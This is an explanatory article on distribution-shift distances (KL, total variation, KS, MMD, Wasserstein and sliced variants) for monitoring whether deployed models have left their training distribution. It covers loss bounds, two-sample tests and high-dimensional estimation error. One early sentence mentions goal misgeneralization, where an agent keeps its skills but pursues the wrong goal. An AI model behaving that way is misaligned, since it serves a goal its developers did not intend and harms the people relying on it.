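# Distribution-shift distances and their use in detecting when deployed models leave the training distribution

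## Measuring how far two distributions are apart

A distribution-shift distance measures how much the data a machine-learning model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. Developers test a model on examples from the same source as its training data, so the accuracy they measure is a good guide only while new cases come from that source. If a hospital replaces its scanners or customers change their habits, that accuracy may no longer hold.

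A probability distribution describes a source of data by assigning a probability to every event that could occur. The training distribution produced the model's training data, and the deployment distribution produces the inputs the model meets in use. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. Engineers compute distances between the two distributions to catch a shift before anyone has counted the model's mistakes. In general, they cannot infer harm from a large distance or safety from a small one. These inferences are also doubtful for goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

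### Three kinds of shift

Write X for an input and Y for its label, the answer the model should give. The joint distribution of the two splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of a label given the input. Each kind of shift changes one factor while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. Suppose a model that estimates home prices from floor area and location is trained in a district of small flats and then used in one of large houses. Any given home would still sell for the same price. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the cases with each label look the same. For example, more patients have flu in winter, but flu causes coughing and fever in any season. In concept drift, the relation between input and label changes. When people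 leave a city, the same flat sells for less, so a model trained on the old prices is wrong even about flats like those in its training data.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe less obvious cases from medicine in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. A new blood test can cause covariate shift if its results are not comparable with the old one's, and new treatment guidelines can cause concept drift. They also describe a feedback loop in which staff give extra care to patients at high risk of readmission, fewer of those patients come back, and their symptoms become associated with low risk in the data.

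Inputs are available as soon as a model is in use, but labels often arrive late, cost money, or never come, so most monitoring compares only inputs. Label shift usually changes the input distribution too. For example, more flu cases mean more patients with fevers. Pure concept drift doesn't change P(X), so every distance between the input distributions before and after the drift is zero.

### Comparing probabilities value by value

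The definitions below share one small example. In training, a sensor returned the readings {1, 2, 3, 4}, each with probability 1/4. In one deployment it returns {2, 3, 4, 5}, and in another {1, 2, 3, 100}. Most people would find the second change more alarming because of the 100.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over cases from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each value's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is also the extra message length from encoding data from P with a code designed for Q. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if P gives some probability to a value that Q excludes. It is infinite for both deployments, because reading 1 is missing from {2, 3, 4, 5} and reading 4 is missing from {1, 2, 3, 100}. It remains infinite if P and Q are swapped, because neither 5 nor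 100 occurs in training. For this reason, Dolin and colleagues recommend KL divergence only for distributions that overlap completely. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an even mixture of the two and stays finite. It is 1/4 of a bit in both comparisons.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

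TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no values in common. For the deployment readings {2, 3, 4, 5}, the event "the reading is 1" has probability 1/4 in training and 0 in deployment. No other event has a larger difference, so the distance is 1/4. For {1, 2, 3, 100}, the event "the reading is 4" gives the same distance.

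The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic applies to a single variable and uses the cumulative distribution function, F(x), which is the probability of a value at or below x:

KS = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution curves F, for training, and G, for deployment. Suppose the training readings are {1, 2, 3, 4}. If the deployment readings are {2, 3, 4, 5}, the curves are 1/4 apart all the way from 1 to 5. If the deployment readings are {1, 2, 3, 100}, the curves coincide up to 4 and then stay 1/4 apart until 100. The KS statistic is 1/4 in both cases. It depends only on the order of the readings, so it stays the same if an engineer changes the units. For the same reason, a reading of 100 raises it no more than a reading of 5 does.

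### Comparing similarities

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) brings in some geometry. It relies on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/γ²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the width γ controls. With X and X′ independent draws from P, and Z and Z′ from Q,

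MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Z, Z′) − 2 E k(X, Z)

where E denotes an average. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity across them. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, note that for "characteristic" kernels, the Gaussian among them, MMD is zero only if P and Q are the same.

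MMD depends heavily on the choice of width. With γ = 1, readings a few units apart count as wholly dissimilar, and MMD is 0.354 for both deployments. With γ = 10, it is 0.136 for {2, 3, 4, 5} and 0.354 for {1, 2, 3, 100}, which matches the intuition that the second deployment has shifted further. Even then, MMD cannot go higher than 0.354 here because Gaussian similarity cannot drop below zero. Replacing the 100 with 1,000 would leave MMD unchanged.

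### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats each distribution as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other. A coupling, or transport plan, π is a joint distribution of pairs (X, X′) in which X follows P and X′ follows Q. In other words, it lists how much probability moves from each point to each other point. Then

W1(P, Q) = min over couplings π of Eπ d(X, X′)

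where Eπ is the average over the pairs in the plan and d is the ground metric, the distance between single data points. For two samples of equal size, this amounts to finding the one-to-one pairing with the smallest average distance.

To turn {1, 2, 3, 4} into {2, 3, 4, 5}, we can move every reading up by one, for an average distance of 1. Moving only the 1 to 5 gives the same average, 4 × 1/4 = 1. For {1, 2, 3, 100}, the best plan moves only the 4 to 100, for an average distance of 96 × 1/4 = 24. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) proves that W1 is never smaller than the difference between the means. The means here differ by 1 and 24, so no plan can have a smaller average distance than these.

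The related distance W2 averages the squared distances that points move and then takes the square root, so long moves count more. The W2 distance from {1, 2, 3, 4} is 1 to {2, 3, 4, 5} and 48 to {1, 2, 3, 100}.

For a single variable nobody needs to search over plans, because W1 has a closed form:

W1(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

F⁻¹(u) is the u-th quantile, the value below which a fraction u of the probability lies. In practice, one sorts both samples, pairs their values in order from smallest to largest, and averages the distances between pairs. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) gives a short proof that pairing equal quantiles minimizes the average distance. The distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate them. Under any plan, the share of pairs that a threshold t separates is at least |F(t) − G(t)|, so the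 average distance is at least the area between the two cumulative curves. Pairing equal quantiles attains that area. The KS statistic is the greatest height of the gap between the curves, whereas W1 is the gap's area. A gap of height 1/4 is 4 units wide in one deployment and 96 units wide in the other.

There is a third way to write W1, known as the dual form:

W1(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz functions f of E f(X) − E f(X′)

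Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, explain duality with a shipping example. An operator wants to ship goods from warehouses to factories as cheaply as possible. A vendor offers to do it for a collection price at each warehouse plus a delivery price at each factory. The operator should refuse if, for any warehouse and factory, the two prices add up to more than the cost of shipping directly between them. The most the vendor can charge in total under that constraint equals the cost of the cheapest shipping plan. When the shipping cost is a distance, a single price function f can replace both price lists. This function must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. In the sensor example, f(x) = −x is enough and again gives 1 and 24.

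Total variation, KS and MMD are each the largest difference between a function's mean under one distribution and its mean under the other. They differ only in which functions are permitted. Total variation allows any function with values between 0 and 1, KS allows functions with a single step from 0 to 1, and MMD allows functions in a unit ball defined by the kernel.

| Distance from {1, 2, 3, 4} | to {2, 3, 4, 5} | to {1, 2, 3, 100} |
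|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| KS statistic | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, width 1 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, width 10 | 0.136 | 0.354 |
| W1 | 1 | 24 |
| W2 | 1 | 48 |
| W1 after taking natural logarithms | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The last row shows how much Wasserstein distance depends on the ground metric, the chosen distance between single points. The shift involving the 100 is 24 times as large as the other on the raw scale, but only twice as large on a logarithmic scale, which many engineers would choose for a quantity that ranges from 1 to 100. Even switching from centimetres to millimetres multiplies W1 by ten. Wasserstein distance is therefore only as meaningful as its ground metric, and while sensor readings have a fairly natural one, photographs do not.

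### Deciding whether a distance is larger than chance

The distance between two samples is rarely zero, even when both come from the same distribution. A two-sample test is used to decide whether an observed distance is too large to attribute to chance. Its null hypothesis is that both samples come from one distribution, and the p-value is the probability, if that is true, of a distance at least as large as the one observed. The permutation method estimates the p-value without assuming anything about the shape of the data. In the procedure Dolin and colleagues describe, the analyst computes the distance, pools the two samples, randomly shuffles the labels "training" and "deployment", splits the pool by label, and computes the distance again. After perhaps 1,000 rounds, the estimated p-value is the share of shuffles whose distance matched or exceeded the original. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S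 rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) is among the papers that add 1 to both the number of such shuffles and the number of rounds, so that the estimate is never exactly zero. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that the test holds its false-alarm rate to the chosen level at any sample size, because under the null hypothesis the labels carry no information and every shuffle is equally likely.

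The sensor readings show that a large distance is not always evidence of a shift. Eight pooled readings can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. For {1, 2, 3, 100}, all 70 splits give a W1 of at least 24, the observed distance, because one group must contain the 100. The p-value is therefore 1. The p-value for {2, 3, 4, 5} is also 1. With more data, smaller differences can be detected. By the usual large-sample formula, a KS gap of 1/4 becomes significant at the 0.05 level with about 60 readings on each side. For inputs with many dimensions, such as images, Wasserstein distance can require far larger samples.

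### From distance to loss

A significant shift may still be harmless. Wasserstein distance is attractive because, under certain conditions, it gives an upper bound on how much a shift can harm a model's performance.

Let ℓ(x) be the model's expected loss at input x, that is, its average penalty over the labels that occur with that input. Suppose ℓ is L-Lipschitz, so that |ℓ(x) − ℓ(x′)| is at most L · d(x, x′). Suppose also that the labelling rule P(Y | X) is unchanged, so that the same function ℓ applies in training and in deployment. Write R(P) and R(Q) for the average loss in each. For any plan π that pairs training inputs X with deployment inputs X′,

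|R(Q) − R(P)| = |Eπ( ℓ(X′) − ℓ(X) )| ≤ Eπ |ℓ(X′) − ℓ(X)| ≤ L · Eπ d(X, X′)

This holds for every plan, including the cheapest, and therefore

|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ L · W1(P, Q)

If the expected loss changes by at most 0.01 per unit of the sensor's scale, the average loss can rise by at most 0.01 for {2, 3, 4, 5} and at most 0.24 for {1, 2, 3, 100}. Total variation gives a simpler bound. If the loss is between 0 and 1, its average cannot change by more than the total variation, however sharply the loss varies. But when two distributions share no values, total variation is always 1 and the bound is uninformative, while Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart they are.

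The inequality puts an upper limit on the harm from a shift, so a large distance does not imply large harm. For example, an alarm that should ring at any reading above 3, and does, is correct at both 4 and 100. If a quarter of the readings shift from 4 to 100, W1 is 24 but the shift causes no harm.

A small W1 can still allow a large rise in expected loss, because L may be very large. For example, readings might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 until a fine ripple changes their density to 1 + sin(2πkx), for some whole number k. W1 between the two distributions is 1/(2πk), which is about 0.0016 when k is 100, but total variation stays near 0.32 however fine the ripple. If a model erred exactly where the ripple raises the density, its error rate would rise by 0.32. No finite L describes this model, because its expected loss jumps between 0 and 1 from one reading to another. Few real models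 fail in such a contrived pattern, but classifiers often have sharp boundaries between right and wrong answers.

The bound also fails when the labelling rule changes. Suppose new safety rules require the alarm to ring above 2 instead of 3, and the readings are still {1, 2, 3, 4}. W1 between the inputs is 0, but the alarm now gets one reading in four wrong. One remedy is to measure the distance between complete data points, as the derivation in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) permits. If each point includes its label, a changed rule adds to the distance, but the analyst needs labels from deployment.

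*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) states the same bound for covariate shift but requires only that the loss be Lipschitz in the input for each fixed label, which is not enough. For example, if danger means any reading above 3, an alarm that never rings has a loss of 1 at every input for the label "danger" and 0 at every input for "no danger". L can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero, yet the error rate is 1/4 on {1, 2, 3, 4} and 1/2 on {2, 3, 4, 5}. The Lipschitz condition has to cover the expected loss, which includes how labels vary from one input to the next.

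Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, deal with both problems by adding a term for the labels:

deployment error ≤ training error + (model slope × loss slope) × input shift + (label slope) × label shift

The slopes are Lipschitz constants, and the input shift is a slightly smoothed version of W1. Chen and Xia measure the label shift by comparing the labels of each pair of inputs matched by the transport plan. Earlier theories compared the old and new labelling rules at the same input, but that comparison is undefined if the input never occurred in training, because it has no training label. For the alarm that never rings, the model slope is 0 and the label term is 1/4, so the bound is 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2, which equals the true error.

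Chen and Xia applied the method to a Kaggle contest on enzyme stability that thousands of participants had failed to solve. The data contain 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families, and contestants had to predict transition temperatures for families absent from training. Chen and Xia trained a small neural network on 60 families and computed the bound for each of the other 120. The bound followed the measured error closely, and the large label term explained most of the failure. Monitoring only the inputs would have missed this main cause. But the method needs labels from the new families, so it is better suited to diagnosis than to early warning.

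Even when the labelling rule does not change, L is difficult to obtain for a large network. Anjidani and colleagues instead use a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, of the loss gradients on held-out data. This is a sensible estimate of typical steepness, but it replaces a guarantee with an approximation. Chen and Xia measure distance on the representation, the numbers a network computes from an input, so they need only the slope of the final layer.

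### Four uses of a distance

Engineers use these distances for four purposes, and a distance that serves one of them well may serve another badly.

The most common use of these distances is to test whether a batch of data, such as this week's, has shifted from the training data. The two-sample test detects only whether there is a shift. Dolin and colleagues distinguish it from a test of whether the shift is harmful, meaning that performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the user sets. This second test needs labels.

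Flagging a single input, or out-of-distribution detection, is a different problem because there is only one point, not a distribution, to compare with the training data. W1 can still be computed. Only one plan exists between one point and the training data, so W1 is the average distance to the training points, which is 2.5 for a reading of 5 and 97.5 for a reading of 100. But if half the training readings were at 0 and half at 10, a new reading of 5 would have the same average distance, 5, as an ordinary reading of 0. Practical detectors therefore need a score that reflects where the training data lie.

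Ranking shifts by severity requires a magnitude. A p-value is unsuitable because it shrinks as samples grow, even if the shift stays the same. W1 gives a magnitude, but the ratio in the sensor example was 24, 2 or 1, depending on the scale and the distance. Any such ranking may not match the ranking by lost accuracy, so it should be checked against measured losses.

Distributionally robust optimization uses the distance during training. The developer fixes a radius δ and trains the model to do well on the worst distribution within that distance of the training data. The Lipschitz argument applies again. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that the worst-case loss within a W1 radius of δ exceeds the ordinary loss by at most δ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and by exactly that amount under some further conditions. Under those conditions, training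 for the worst nearby distribution is equivalent to penalizing a model whose loss changes steeply. The developer still has to choose δ before knowing how far the deployment data will move.

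## Estimating Wasserstein distance in high dimensions

Engineers have only samples from the training and deployment distributions, so they use W1 between the samples to estimate W1 between the distributions. The estimate is close when there are enough readings from a single sensor, but it can be far off for images with thousands of pixel values.

A controlled experiment can isolate the estimation error by computing W1 between two samples from the same known distribution. The true distance is zero, so any nonzero result is error.

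### Why the estimate is not zero

Suppose the known distribution is uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube and each sample has n points. A transport plan moves every point of the first sample onto points of the second, so each point travels at least the distance to its nearest neighbour in the second sample. W1 is therefore at least the average of these nearest-neighbour distances.

In many dimensions this distance cannot be small, because n points leave too much of the cube empty. The region within distance r of one point is a ball of volume V_d r^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Together, n such balls cover at most n V_d r^d of the cube, wherever the points lie. Averaging over all positions in the cube gives

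average distance to the nearest of n points ≥ d/(d + 1) · (n V_d)^(−1/d)

| Dimension d | Lower limit, 1,000 points | Lower limit, 1,000,000 points | Average distance between two random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.0047 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 4.08 |
| 3,072 | 13.40 | 13.37 | 22.63 |

A thousand times more data cuts the limit to a tenth in three dimensions, but barely changes it in the 3,072 dimensions of a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. A monitor set to signal a shift at a W1 of 13 would raise an alarm on every batch of unchanged data.

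The expected error in estimating W1 from n samples in d dimensions shrinks like n^(−1/d). Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit this result to Richard Dudley, who published it in 1969. For any distribution with a density, the expected W1 between the distribution and a sample of n points is at least a constant times n^(−1/d). If the distribution is also bounded and d is greater than 2, it is at most another constant times n^(−1/d). The expected distance between two samples of n points is between one and two times this error, so it shrinks at the same rate.

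Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved upper bounds that hold at every sample size if extreme values are rare enough. For W1, the bound on the error is of order n^(−1/2) in one dimension, n^(−1/2) log(1 + n) in two, and n^(−1/d) in three or more. To show that the n^(−1/d) rate is the best possible for a cube, they divide the cube into about n smaller ones. A fixed share of these contain no sample point by chance, and much of the probability in each empty cube has to travel a distance comparable to its side, which is of order n^(−1/d).

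At this rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much at d = 10 and about 10^30 times at d = 100. This growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, also affects robust training if the developer wants a radius large enough to cover the sampling error.

Weed and Bach show that the lower bound holds for any n points, even if they are placed as well as possible, so the error is not due to an unlucky sample. They also show that W1 stays very close to its expected value from one sample to the next. Averaging over many batches therefore makes the estimate more precise but does not remove its bias.

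Estimation error can also hide a real shift. Suppose two samples of 10,000 points come from the same Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with independent coordinates of variance 1. Two random points lie about √(2 · 3,072) = 78.4 apart, and the nearest of 10,000 points to a given point is about 75 away. The estimated W1 between the samples therefore lies between roughly 75 and 78. If the mean of the second sample's distribution shifts by 5, the true W1 rises from 0 to 5, but the typical distance between points in different samples rises only from √6,144 ≈ 78.4 to √6,169 ≈ 78.5. An engineer who subtracted the no-shift value from the estimate would get about 0.2 instead of 5.

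### Data with fewer dimensions than they appear to have

Real images do not fill the space of possible pixel values. If photographs of an object differ only in viewing angle, distance and lighting, a few numbers determine all 3,072 pixel values. The relevant dimension is then the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data vary.

Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on a version of this number. For data spread over a smooth k-dimensional surface, with k greater than 2, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/k), whatever the number of pixels. With k = 10, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 2^3,072 times. *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance* (2026) shows that Fournier and Guillin's bounds on the probability of a large error also hold if the dimension of the region containing the data replaces d.

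A little random noise in every pixel gives the data all 3,072 dimensions again. But Weed and Bach find that if the data are scaled to have diameter at most 1 and lie within a small distance ε of a k-dimensional set, the error still follows the faster k-dimensional rate until n reaches about (3ε)^(−k). Tight clusters have a similar effect. With m clusters of radius Δ, the expected W1 error is at most 12√(m/n) for n up to m/(2Δ)². For ten clusters of radius 0.01, this bound holds for samples of up to 25,000 points, but at that size it is still 0.24.

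An engineer rarely knows the intrinsic dimension, and even a dimension of 10 requires many samples. The low-dimensional rates explain why W1 sometimes works better on images than the pixel count suggests, but an unadjusted estimate is still not a reliable measure of the true distance.

### Testing for a shift without trusting the distance

A monitor may not need an accurate distance to decide whether a shift has occurred. In a permutation test, the distance between shuffled samples is inflated too, so a W1 of 75 is not evidence of a shift if the shuffled samples also give 75.

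Comparing the training data with a validation set from the same source gives a baseline that takes less computation. The Wasserstein drift detector in dataeval, a Python library, divides the distance between training and operational data by the distance between training and validation data. By default, it reports drift if the ratio exceeds 1.4.

This ratio depends on the sample sizes. The detector works on one feature at a time, and for a single feature the distance between two unshifted samples of sizes n and m is proportional to √(1/n + 1/m). The example in the documentation has 200 training points, 100 validation points and 50 test points, so the expected ratio is about 1.3 even with no drift. The validation set should therefore be about as large as the batches that engineers plan to monitor. The detector also reports overall drift if any feature crosses the threshold, so with 64 features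 a false alarm is very likely.

Both methods can control false alarms, but neither restores the test's power, the probability of detecting a real shift. If dataeval's ratio rule were applied to the joint distance between the 3,072-dimensional Gaussians, the mean would have to move by more than 70 to trigger an alarm. Measuring the distance separately for each feature avoids this problem but misses any change in how features vary together.

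A permutation test is more sensitive because it compares the distance with its random variation rather than with its size. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) derives how far apart two distributions must be for a W1 permutation test to detect the difference reliably. The underlying bound worsens with dimension, although for data on a flat k-dimensional subspace W1 behaves as it would in k dimensions. A better test cannot remove the problem entirely. According to Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, the smallest W1 that any test can detect in the worst case shrinks only like n^(−c/d), for some constant c greater than 1, though some shifts of that size are much easier to detect.

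Maximum mean discrepancy can also suffer from the curse of dimensionality, although it once seemed not to because the error in estimating it is of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) explains that a small error does not help if the true distance shrinks even faster as dimensions are added.

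Reddi and colleagues also object to how earlier researchers simulated the performance of tests as the dimension d grows. Suppose two Gaussians differ in their means. If every new coordinate adds another difference of 1, the problem gets easier as d grows, so the test looks good. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the KL divergence constant instead. For the Gaussians, this means that only the first coordinate differs and the rest are noise.

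Under this rule, the power of MMD fell as dimension grew in all their simulations, at every kernel width they tried. The simulations compared Gaussians with different means, Gaussians with different variances, and Laplace distributions with different means. They found the same decline for distance correlation, a statistic that tests whether two variables are independent, but did not test Wasserstein distance.

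What they derived mathematically is the size of MMD itself. For two Gaussians with variance σ² in every coordinate and means a distance |m| apart, a kernel of width σ√d gives

MMD² ≈ |m|² / (e σ² (d + 2))

where e is about 2.718. With |m| = σ = 1, this is 0.031 at d = 10, 0.0036 at d = 100 and 0.00012 at d = 3,072. A decline in proportion to 1/d is the best that any width achieves here, and with much narrower kernels MMD² shrinks exponentially. Reddi and colleagues left a formal proof about power to later work. The same group supplied one for a faster version of the MMD test in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (2014). For a mean shift with a constant signal-to-noise ratio, power approaches 1 if the number of samples grows faster than the dimension. That is a heavy requirement, but far milder than the exponential one for estimating W1.

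At ordinary sample sizes, adding dimensions can make a shift much harder to detect. In simulations for *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, Hu and Lin (2026) drew 250 points from each distribution and added dimensions while keeping the shift fixed. A standard MMD test detected a mean shift in 91% of trials at 60 dimensions, 61% at 200 and 34% at 500. For a change in the correlations among 60 coordinates, its detection rate fell from 94% to 5% and stayed there, which is no better than chance because the test's false-alarm rate was also set to 5%.

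### Averaging over one-dimensional projections

In one dimension, W1 is easy to estimate and requires only sorting. The sliced Wasserstein distance takes advantage of this. It projects both distributions onto a line, computes the one-dimensional distance, and averages over all directions of the line:

SW_p(P, Q)^p = average over unit vectors θ of W_p(θ·X, θ·X′)^p

Here X follows P, X′ follows Q, and θ·X is the position of X along the direction θ. In practice, software averages over a random sample of directions.

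Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, prove that for log-concave distributions, which include all Gaussians, the error in estimating SW1 from n samples is of order n^(−1/2). The constant depends on the largest variance in any direction but not on the dimension d. Monitoring data often arrive as a sequence in which each value depends on the previous one, and *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies dimension-free rates for such sequences.

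However, averaging dilutes a shift that lies in one direction. Suppose two Gaussians have equal covariance and their means differ by the vector m. One is a shifted copy of the other, so W1 and W2 are both |m|. After projection onto θ, the means differ by θ·m and the shapes still match, so the one-dimensional W2 is |θ·m|. In any set of d perpendicular directions, the squares of these projections add up to |m|², and by symmetry each has the same average, |m|²/d. Therefore

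SW2 = |m| / √d

At d = 3,072 the shift looks 55 times smaller than it is. An engineer could multiply the result by √d, but this would multiply the sampling error by the same factor. The sampling error is of order 1/√n, so bringing it below |m|/√d requires on the order of d/|m|² points, or about 3,000 for a mean shift of 1. Many services can collect that many points, but not 2^d.

The dilution also matters for estimating harm. W1 limits how much the average loss can rise, but the limit no longer holds if SW1 or SW2 replaces W1. If a model's expected loss rises by L per unit of movement along m, the mean shift raises its average loss by L|m|, which is 55 times the rise calculated from the sliced distance.

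Multiplying by √d corrects the bound for this simple shift, but not in general. *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (Niles-Weed and Shkrob, 2026) reviews the best possible guarantee for distributions in a ball of fixed size in three or more dimensions, which is that W1 is at most a constant times SW1^(1/d). Ignoring the constant, a sliced distance of 0.001 allows a W1 of 0.5 in ten dimensions and 0.93 in a hundred.

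Tran and Schreuder built a permutation test on the sliced distance. They proved that if the number of directions grows in proportion to n, the test detects any shift whose sliced distance exceeds a constant times n^(−1/2). They also proved that no test can improve on this rate. In their experiments it performed consistently well without tuning. For example, it could distinguish handwritten 6s from a mixture of 85% 6s and 15% 9s. But on a simple mean shift between Gaussians, it was weaker than MMD with any of three kernels. Using more directions improved its power but required more computation.

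### Searching for the most revealing projection

The max-sliced distance avoids dilution by replacing the average with a maximum:

MSW_p(P, Q) = max over unit vectors θ of W_p(θ·X, θ·X′)

For the two Gaussians, the best direction points along m, and the distance in that direction is the full |m|. Searching for the best direction adds some sampling error, because the search also finds directions in which two unshifted samples differ by chance. For log-concave data that vary in all d dimensions, Nietert and colleagues bound the error of the max-sliced W1 by roughly √(d log n / n), once n is well above d. *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (Boedihardjo, 2024) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds under more general conditions, and the rate in n does not worsen with dimension.

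Finding the maximum is also hard. Nietert and colleagues show that a common algorithm finds a locally best direction in reasonable time, but the method they analyse for finding the best direction overall needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. A monitor that stops at a local optimum may miss the direction of the shift and report a small distance.

Some shifts are barely visible in any one-dimensional projection. Niles-Weed and Shkrob prove that the best general bound on W1 in terms of the max-sliced distance is W1 ≤ constant × MSW1^(2/(d+2)), where d is the dimension. To show that no larger exponent is possible, they construct distributions from many thin discs facing different directions and alter each disc slightly across its thickness. Projecting onto a line reveals the change in a disc only if the line is nearly perpendicular to that disc. Any given line is nearly perpendicular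 to very few discs, while W1 adds up the changes in all of them. Niles-Weed and Shkrob conclude that both sliced distances are "exponentially coarser" than W1 as the dimension grows.

Projecting onto k dimensions instead of one preserves more of the structure. The projection-robust distance is

PW_k(P, Q) = max over k-dimensional projections U of W1(UX, UX′)

Hu and Lin note that the projected distance equals the full W1 if the two distributions differ only within a k-dimensional subspace. For a fixed projection with k of at least 3, the sampling error is of order n^(−1/k), and searching for the best projection adds an error that depends on d. The user has to choose a k large enough to capture the whole shift but small enough to avoid the curse of dimensionality.

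The related subspace robust distance reverses the order of the two choices, first fixing a transport plan and then finding the k dimensions in which that plan moves points the furthest. *Convergence rate of empirical measures in the subspace robust Wasserstein distance* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether this distance avoids the curse of dimensionality. For a fixed dimension d, a short argument supports the view that it does not. Under any plan, some set of k directions accounts for at least k/d of the average squared movement. The subspace robust distance is therefore at least √(k/d) times W2, and its sampling error cannot shrink faster than that of W2.

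Hu and Lin designed a test around a learned projection. They split the data in half and use the first half to find a projection that separates the samples, then train a small neural network to approximate the 1-Lipschitz function f from the dual form of W1. On the second half, they test whether the average of f differs between the samples. Because they don't use the second half to find the projection or f, the null distribution is simple and the test needs no shuffling. They repeat this for several values of k and several limits on how many coordinates the projection may use, and combine the results into one statistic.

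The table compares this test with an earlier permutation test that uses a three-dimensional projection. Each entry is the share of shifts detected with 250 points per sample and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Shift | Test | d = 60 | d = 200 | d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Three-dimensional projection | 69% | 38% | 14% |
| Mean | Hu and Lin | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Variance | Three-dimensional projection | 100% | 96% | 50% |
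| Variance | Hu and Lin | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation | Three-dimensional projection | 100% | 99% | 14% |
| Correlation | Hu and Lin | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results are impressive, but the mean and variance shifts suit the method, since nearly all of the change is in the first few coordinates. Hu and Lin's theory also suggests that the test does better on such shifts. If a projection that uses only a few coordinates reveals the shift, the size of shift the test can detect depends on d only through log d. If the projection needs many coordinates, the test needs a larger shift or more data.

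### Smoothing away the fine detail

Much of the error in W1 comes from small gaps between sample points, so another remedy is to blur them. The entropic version adds a penalty to the transport problem:

W_ε(P, Q) = min over couplings π of [ Eπ c(X, X′) + ε · KL(π ‖ P ⊗ Q) ]

Here c is the cost of moving one point to another, and P ⊗ Q is the plan that pairs points independently at random. The penalty favours plans that spread each point's probability over many destinations. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this problem quickly by rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix in turn. Since W_ε(P, P) is generally not zero, practitioners correct for it with the Sinkhorn divergence:

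S_ε(P, Q) = W_ε(P, Q) − ½ W_ε(P, P) − ½ W_ε(Q, Q)

Aude Genevay and colleagues proved in 2019 that for bounded data, a smooth cost and a fixed ε, the sampling error is of order n^(−1/2). Their constant grows roughly like ε^(−d/2) as ε shrinks, so the curse of dimensionality returns as the result approaches the true transport cost. As ε grows, the plan approaches random pairing, and if c is the squared distance, the Sinkhorn divergence approaches the squared difference between the means. With a large ε, it therefore barely responds to changes in spread or shape.

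It is also possible to blur the data directly. Larsson, Park and Wiesel (2025), in *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance*, describe the smooth Wasserstein distance, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to both distributions before comparing them:

W_p^(σ)(P, Q) = W_p(P + noise, Q + noise)

*Mean convergence rates for Gaussian-smoothed Wasserstein distances and classical Wasserstein distances* (2025) gives a convergence rate of n^(−1/2) for the smoothed distance in any dimension, where n is the sample size, if extreme values are rare enough, and they must be rarer in higher dimensions.

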